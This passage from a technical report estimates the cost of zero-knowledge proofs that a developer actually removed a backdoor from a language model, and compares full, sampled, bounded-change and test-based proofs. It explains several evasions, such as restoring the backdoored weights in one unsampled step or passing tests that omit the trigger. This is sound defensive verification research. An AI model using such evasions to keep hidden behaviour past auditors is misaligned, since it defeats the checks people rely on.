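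Short sequences save time only if the developer also trains on fewer tokens, which can change how the procedures rank. LAT with a proved search on 16,000 prompts of 64 tokens would take 68 days, about as long as ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of full-length sequences. Longer sequences may not fit on the GPU. Memory use rises from 27 gigabytes at 512 tokens to 56 at 2,048, and even at that rate of growth, 4,096 tokens would need about 95 gigabytes.

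Training all the weights with Adam adds three commitments per step, which together take 912 seconds. Over 1,000 steps, they add 10.6 days and raise the fine-tuning estimate from 61 to 71 days. At Liang and colleagues' slower rate, the commitments add 56 to 64 days, for a total of 117 to 125 days. That is longer than the 88 days for LAT with LoRA updates and an unproved search. These figures exclude the other extra work of full training, so the real gap could be larger.

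The amount of data has a larger effect. LAT with a proved search takes as long to prove as LoRA fine-tuning on 8.2 times as many sequences, or about 131,000. Akgül and colleagues' full instruction mixture has about 190,000 training examples. If all were full length, ordinary fine-tuning on them would take two years to prove, compared with 497 days for the LAT run. Fine-tuning takes less time to prove than Wanda only on 66 or fewer sequences, which is probably too few to repair a model.

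Distillation stays in last place unless the developer gives up the fresh start or uses far fewer tokens. Mansurov and colleagues' recipe, which starts from a pretrained student and passes three times over 3,000 examples, would take

**9,000 · (94.8 + 47.4) = 1,279,800 seconds, or 15 days**

at 512 tokens per example, which puts it ahead of the LoRA run.

A prover ten times faster at everything would leave the ranking unchanged. Fine-tuning would take six days, LAT with a proved search 50 days, and distillation nearly 200 years. Such a speedup may soon be possible for forward passes. Xia and colleagues list a claim by the company Attestable that it can prove 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights on one H100, a faster GPU than the A100. That is four times the rate F implies for the reference model, and about ten times after adjusting for model size. The claim comes from the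 company's own blog and covers only inference. Faster forward passes alone would cut Wanda to under an hour but shorten distillation by only about 30%, because the student's steps would take as long as before.

Hardware that speeds up only one part of the proof would help less. Openings take 24.5% of a 2,048-token step on the reference model, so making them ten times faster would shorten the step from 327 to about 255 seconds. Xia and colleagues reviewed twenty hardware designs for speeding up zero-knowledge proofs. Only three had been evaluated on neural networks, all convolutional, and none was built specifically for lookups.

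### Combining procedures

When a developer runs several procedures in a row, the total proving time is the sum of their separate proving times, except that each consecutive pair shares a commitment that only has to be computed once. The verifier has to check that each proof starts from the commitment where the previous one ended. A single seed, drawn after the developer commits to the old weights, the data and the complete sequence of procedures, can determine all the random choices. If the developer got a new seed for each stage, it could abandon a run after seeing an intermediate result it didn't like.

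Magnitude pruning followed by the LoRA run takes 61 days plus about 11 minutes to prove, since fine-tuning can reuse the commitment to the pruned weights. Wanda would add six hours, or 0.4%. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning after pruning stopped some backdoors that pruning alone missed. A developer who already plans to prove fine-tuning can add pruning with almost no extra proving time.

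LoRA fine-tuning can undo the pruning. If pruning sets a weight to zero and the product of the two LoRA matrices contains 0.02 at that position, the repaired model has a weight of 0.02 there. A developer who wants all pruned weights to stay zero can apply the mask again at the end. This requires one more commitment and a proof of the multiplication, which together probably take about ten minutes, but the resulting model differs from the one that training optimized. Applying the mask at every step avoids this, but the prover then has to handle a table as large as the model each time. At one commitment per step, that adds 3.5 days to the run.

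Merging before fine-tuning adds between 5 and 30 minutes. Merging afterwards takes a little more work because the verifier can't compute a commitment to the product of the LoRA matrices from the commitments to the matrices. The prover has to commit to the full repaired weights, which takes another 304 seconds, and prove that they are the sum of the frozen weights and that product. The verifier can then average the models as usual.

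Fine-tuning followed by LAT takes 61 + 497 = 558 days. Fine-tuning adds enough time here that the developer should have evidence that it helps. Evidence for each procedure separately isn't enough, because one stage could weaken the other's effect. The trials with planted backdoors should therefore use the same sequence as the repair.

### Proving steps in parallel

The 61 days for fine-tuning are GPU time, so a developer who runs the whole procedure first and then proves the steps in parallel can finish much sooner. At Liao and colleagues' 1.12 seconds per example for the 7-billion-weight model, training on 16,000 examples takes about five hours, and the reference model might need twice as long.

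With 61 GPUs, the proof then takes about a day. With 1,000 GPUs, each handles 16 sequences and finishes in 16 · 327 = 5,232 seconds, or 87 minutes. Different GPUs can prove sequences from the same batch if each proof includes a commitment to its sequence's gradients. The commitments are additive, so combining the gradients takes almost no work. On 1,000 GPUs, LAT with a proved search would take about 12 hours. Distillation would take 72 days on 10,000 GPUs.

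Checkpoint storage depends on how many weights change. Rank-8 LoRA matrices for all 40 value projections contain 3.3 million numbers. At four bytes per number, one checkpoint takes up 13 megabytes and 1,000 take up 13 gigabytes. A checkpoint of all the weights and Adam's two averages takes up 13 billion · 3 · 4 bytes = 156 gigabytes. Saving one after every step would take 156 terabytes for the fine-tuning run and about 9.7 petabytes for distillation.

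The developer doesn't need to save a checkpoint at every step. With one every 50 steps, the fine-tuning run needs only 3.1 terabytes of storage, and each group of GPUs can recompute the steps in between. The recomputation must match the original run exactly, which fixed-point arithmetic makes possible. Groups that share a checkpoint must also use the same random padding when they commit to it, or their commitments won't match. For LAT, the developer doesn't need to store the perturbations, because each GPU can repeat the search for them on its own sequences.

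To split a single step between GPUs, the developer can also save the activations that pass between blocks of layers. Xia and colleagues cite a fine-tuning system that stores 179 to 304 gigabytes of this data per 2,048 examples for a model with 14 billion weights. At that rate, 16,000 examples would need 1.4 to 2.4 terabytes. The system also commits to the data during training, which slows training by 11 to 36%.

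At 46.9 seconds per proof, the auditor would need 8.7 days on one GPU to check all 16,000 sequences separately. Nobody has measured how long it takes to combine such proofs through recursion for a model of this size, and the GPU times in the comparison don't include that step.

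## Cheaper proofs: sampled steps, bounded changes and tested outcomes

Proving every step of the LoRA run on the reference model takes an estimated 61 days of GPU time, and proving distillation takes about 2,000 years. To shorten this, a developer could prove only a random sample of the steps, a limit on how far the weights moved, or the finished model's score on a test. Each of these makes it easier for a dishonest developer to keep the backdoor than a full proof would.

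### Proving a random sample of the steps

The developer runs the whole procedure and commits to the weights after every step. The auditor then picks some steps at random, and the developer proves only those. The auditor has to pick them after the developer has committed, because a developer who knew the sample in advance could cheat in the other steps.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed a system of this kind for pretraining large models. Before training, the developer publishes commitments to the dataset, the starting weights and a specification of the procedure. At every step, the GPUs hash six tables of activations per layer, and the developer publishes the hashes in a chain where each entry depends on the one before. Meanwhile, the auditor commits to a secret seed. When the chain is complete, the auditor signs its last entry and reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers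 and table entries to check. The developer then reruns those steps from stored weights and proves that the results match the chain, with any missing answer counted as a failure.

Because the proofs cover the GPU's own floating-point operations, they check only 4,605 random entries of each matrix product. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about one in 10²⁰.

Smaller changes are much easier to hide. In a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weight gradients, one neuron's weights account for 1/4,096 of the entries. Checking a sample of 4,605 entries would catch a change to that neuron's entries about 68% of the time, and a change to the entries for 100 individual weights less than 3% of the time. A backdoor may depend on only a few neurons, so small changes can matter. A developer who runs the removal procedure in fixed-point arithmetic can avoid the problem by proving each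 sampled step in full with sumchecks.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights. Most of this comes from forcing the GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order, so that a rerun gives identical results. That slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2% in their tests on a 7-billion-weight model, depending on the sequence length. They expect the hashing to add another 0.5 to 1.5%. The proofs would add only about 0.33% to a training budget of $100 million, but only ten of them would cover a complete step, and each of those would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs. The other 10,600 or so would cover smaller pieces, such as a single matrix product.

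Nobody has built the system yet. The researchers think a first working version would take about three years, and they list thirteen unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass of a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has done. They concede that their assumed proving speed, a million constraints per second on each GPU, may be optimistic.

Their design includes a device that records the traffic between machines, as independent evidence that the training took place. The device can't record traffic inside a machine, so it would add nothing to the audit of a LoRA run on a single server.

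### How many altered steps a sample catches

Suppose that d of the T steps in a run break the declared procedure. One random draw misses them with probability 1 − d/T, so k independent draws catch at least one with probability

**1 − (1 − d/T)^k**

If a developer alters 10 of 1,000 steps and the auditor draws 100, each draw misses the altered steps with probability 0.99. All 100 miss with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the chance of detection is about 63%. That chance rises to 65% if the auditor never draws the same step twice.

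The table applies the formula to a run of 1,000 steps. The proving times are for the LoRA run on the reference model, where a step with 16 sequences takes 87 minutes to prove.

| Steps drawn | Proving time | 1 altered step | 10 altered steps | 100 altered steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 hours | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 6 days | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 18 days | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

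The chance of detecting altered steps depends on the share of steps altered and the number sampled, but not on the length of the run. Long procedures therefore benefit most from sampling. Distillation on 260 billion tokens takes about 62,000 steps. Proving 100 of them would take 3.2 years of GPU time, and committing to the weights and Adam's averages after every step would take another 1.8 years at VeriLoRA's rate. The total is five years of GPU time, or about two days on 1,000 GPUs, compared with 2,000 years of GPU time to prove every step.

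For latent adversarial training, proving 100 of the 1,000 steps would take 50 days instead of 497. Proving every update but none of the searches would take 88 days, so sampling is faster, and it also proves the search in each sampled step. Pruning and merging have no training steps to sample.

### One altered step can be enough

Nobody seems to have measured how few altered steps it takes to keep a backdoor, but in principle one is enough. If the auditor doesn't check a step, the weights after it can be anything. A dishonest developer could follow the procedure for 999 of 1,000 steps and replace the repaired weights with the old ones in the other step. In a LoRA run, resetting the LoRA matrices to their starting values would do this.

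An auditor who checks 100 different steps out of 1,000 has a 10% chance of noticing the swap, and would need to check 990 for a 99% chance. Always checking the last step doesn't help much, because the developer can make the swap a few steps earlier and the ordinary steps that follow are unlikely to remove the backdoor. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that their design's chance of catching a single well-chosen bad step is only about equal to the fraction of steps it checks.

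A 10% risk of being caught might deter a company that would then lose its licence or customers, but it is unlikely to deter someone who planted a backdoor for a single valuable attack.

In very long runs, a developer could also blame a mismatch on the hardware. According to figures cited by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, an unnoticed fault corrupts a calculation about once every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. Training a model with 405 billion weights would produce at least a hundred such errors, and a deliberate change could look like one of them. A removal run of ten GPU-hours would probably have none, so the auditor can treat any mismatch as a failure.

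### Proving that a change is small

Swapping in the old weights usually changes the model far more than one training step does, so limiting the change would make the trick harder. In *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, Shang and Chen (2026) present zero-knowledge proofs that two committed models differ only within declared limits, which can apply to the norm of the change, its rank or the number of changed weights.

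To test the norm, the prover multiplies each change by a random +1 or −1 and adds the results. For the changes 3 and −4, whose norm is 5, the sum is 7, −7, 1 or −1. The squares of these sums average 25, the square of the norm. The prover repeats this with many sets of random signs and proves that every sum is below a threshold.

Shang and Chen report that the test rejects any change whose norm is more than 10% over the limit, but their formula for the threshold seems too loose to do this. With the error probability they report, the threshold is about seven or eight times the limit. A change 10% over the limit typically produces sums of only 1.1 times the limit, so it would pass. The prover could instead prove the exact sum of squares with a sumcheck and use a range check on each weight to prevent overflow.

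Rank measures how many products of a column and a row it takes to build a table. The table with rows (2, 4) and (3, 6) has rank 1, since it is the column (2, 3) times the row (1, 2). Written as polynomials, this becomes

**2 + 3x + 4y + 6xy = (2 + 3x) · (1 + 2y)**

The prover commits to the polynomials on both sides, and the verifier compares their values at a random point. For example, at x = 2 and y = 3, both sides equal 56. If the 6 in the table were a 7, the left side would be 62.

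A rank proof suits LoRA because a LoRA update is the product of two narrow matrices, so its rank is low. When a developer adds this update to the frozen weights before releasing the model, the proof shows that the difference between the released and original weights has a rank low enough for LoRA to have produced it. The proof does not show what data the developer trained on, or whether the developer did any training.

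To limit the number of changed weights, the prover commits to a mask that marks them, then proves that the mask has at most k ones and that all other weights stayed the same. This suits pruning, which leaves the remaining weights unchanged. But Shang and Chen report proof sizes for only 100 changed weights per block, and checking time grows with the number of changed weights. Magnitude pruning changes billions of weights in a large model. Counting whole neurons instead of weights would help with rules that remove a few neurons at a time. The proof also guarantees less than a direct proof of magnitude pruning, because it lets the changed weights take any value, not only zero. The direct proof takes only about 16 minutes on the reference model.

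For a model with 7 billion weights, Shang and Chen needed 8.2 minutes on one A100 to produce a 3.8-megabyte proof, and 310 milliseconds to check it. These totals cover thousands of blocks of weights. Checking a single block takes 5 to 14 milliseconds, so combining the checks must save a lot of time.

The proving time doesn't depend on how long the developer trained, so LoRA fine-tuning and latent adversarial training with LoRA updates benefit most. Distillation doesn't benefit, because a student trained from scratch differs from the old model in almost every weight, and the differences follow no simple pattern.

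### Why a small change is no evidence of removal

Shang and Chen assume that the original model is trustworthy and that someone may tamper with it during fine-tuning, but in backdoor removal the original model is the one that may contain the backdoor. A developer who leaves that model unchanged satisfies all three limits, since the norm of the change, its rank and the number of changed weights are all zero.

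Requiring a minimum change wouldn't solve this. In the two-weight network from the fine-tuning example, weights of 3 and 2 turn an input of 2 into an output of 12. Changing the weights to 6 and 1 doesn't change the output for any input. A dishonest developer could use this kind of rescaling to change a model's weights a lot without changing its behaviour.

The limits don't rule out new backdoors either. Arora and colleagues planted working backdoors in language models by training only LoRA matrices, which have low rank by design, although Shang and Chen argue that planting a backdoor typically takes larger or higher-rank changes than ordinary fine-tuning. Shang and Chen also state that their proofs don't certify a model's behaviour.

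Limits are more useful when combined with sampling. Suppose the developer proves for every step, not only the sampled ones, that no trained number moved by more than 0.001. If restoring the backdoor requires moving at least one number by 0.05, the developer has to alter at least 50 steps. With 1,000 steps, 100 random draws would catch at least one altered step more than 99% of the time.

The extra proofs would take little time for rank-8 LoRA on the reference model, because they need 3.3 million comparisons per step, while a full step proof has to cover billions of attention scores for every sequence. The auditor could choose the limit by following Shang and Chen's advice for norms and allowing two to three times the change seen in honest reference runs. The choice of 0.05 is the weak point, because nobody knows how far the weights must move to bring a backdoor back. The distance could be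 very short, as Choi and colleagues feared.

### Testing the finished model

The zkLLMPoT system of Liang and colleagues ignores the procedure and proves how well the finished model does on a test:

1. The auditor chooses a score and the range of values it will accept. The score could be the model's average loss on some texts or a measure of how safely it responds to harmful requests.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
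3. The auditor picks the test inputs.
4. The developer proves the committed model's score on those inputs.

The developer can't train the model to do well on the test, because the weights are fixed before the inputs are known. If the model fails and the developer submits another, the auditor needs new inputs.

Liang and colleagues added up separate benchmarks for the main operations of a forward pass on 512 tokens. By their total, proving these operations takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking takes less than half a second.

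At 131 seconds per input, proving a 1,000-input test on the reference model would take about 36 hours. The proof takes the same time whether the developer merged two models or trained a new one for months, so the time saved is again greatest for distillation.

But such a test can't detect a backdoor if none of its inputs contain the trigger, because a backdoored model behaves normally without it. A dishonest developer can therefore skip the removal, commit to the backdoored weights and truthfully prove a good score.

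An auditor's test inputs are very unlikely to contain the trigger by chance. A 10,000-word list allows a trillion three-word triggers like those of Bouger and colleagues, while 1,000 inputs of 512 tokens contain at most about half a million three-word sequences. If every trigger is equally likely, the chance that the inputs contain the right one is at most about one in two million.

Tests are more useful when an incident has already revealed the trigger, because the auditor can then include it in the tests. They can also show whether the removal damaged the model's normal abilities. Liang and colleagues caution against reading their certificates as a broader guarantee of safety.

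### Proving that a model is near the optimum

For some simple models, a proof about the finished weights can rule out anything left over from the old weights. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) shows how to prove that a model is close to the best possible one for its training objective and data. If there is only one best model, the objective and data determine it, regardless of where training started.

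The method requires a loss that curves upwards everywhere, which gives it a single minimum. For example, the loss (w − 5)² is lowest at w = 5, and its slope is 2 · (w − 5). At w = 5.01, the slope is 0.02. Since the slope changes by 2 for every unit of w, the minimum must be 0.02/2 = 0.01 away. For a model with many weights, the corresponding rule is

**distance to the optimum ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / λ**

where ∇L(w) is the gradient of the loss and λ is a lower limit on how strongly the loss curves. Developers often add a penalty for large weights to the loss. If the rest of the loss is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards, the strength of this penalty can serve as λ.

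The prover therefore has to prove only one gradient calculation over the dataset, however long the training took. It keeps an upper and a lower bound for every intermediate result, so rounding errors can't make the distance look smaller than it is.

Tan and colleagues tested the method on logistic regression and support vector machines, two simple kinds of classifier. Their five datasets had 30,000 to one million examples and 19 to 121 features. The proofs for logistic regression took 0.22 to 4.89 hours on machines with 16 processor cores and required sending 4 to 203 gigabytes of data. All of these proofs established a distance of less than 0.01. Tan and colleagues estimate that an earlier method, which proves all 1,000 passes over the data, would take about 30 times as long on a dataset similar to the one whose proof took longest.

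Their experiments also show how much a dishonest developer could change a model's predictions by choosing the seed. They trained each logistic regression model with 1,000 different seeds. On one dataset, about 13.5% of the confident predictions (probability below 45% or above 55%) switched class for at least one seed. When they picked 1,000 random models within 0.01 of the optimum, no confident prediction switched.

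Even here, a backdoor is still possible. For logistic regression, the error in a predicted probability is at most a quarter of the distance to the optimum times the length of the input. With a distance of 0.01, that limit is 0.05 for an input of length 20 but 0.5 for one of length 200, so a trigger made of extreme values might work. If the training data are poisoned, the optimum itself contains the backdoor.

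The assumptions fail for ordinary deep networks. The weights (3, 2) and (6, 1) in the earlier example give identical outputs, so even a network with two weights has no unique best solution. A backdoored network can also be at a minimum of the loss on clean data, because the backdoor doesn't affect that loss. Tan and colleagues cite research that turns the training of some neural networks into convex problems, but they say their method can't be applied to the networks in Abbaszadeh and colleagues' experiments.

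LoRA doesn't make the problem convex, because it multiplies two trained matrices. Freezing a language model and training only a logistic regression on its activations would satisfy the assumptions, but the frozen layers could still contain the backdoor.

### Replay and trusted hardware

A developer willing to show the weights and data to one trusted person can have that person repeat the run instead of proving it. Liang and colleagues cite *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), a paper on making GPU training reproducible enough for this. Replaying the LoRA run on the reference model would take roughly ten hours instead of 61 days and would check every step.

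Trusted hardware can keep the weights and data secret from the auditor. A chip runs the declared program in a protected mode and signs a statement about what it ran. The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of the protected mode. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this a serious drawback for international agreements because only a few companies make such chips. They also expect chips designed for verification to take six to ten years. Trusting a chip maker may be easier for a company checking a supplier's model than for a government checking a rival's.
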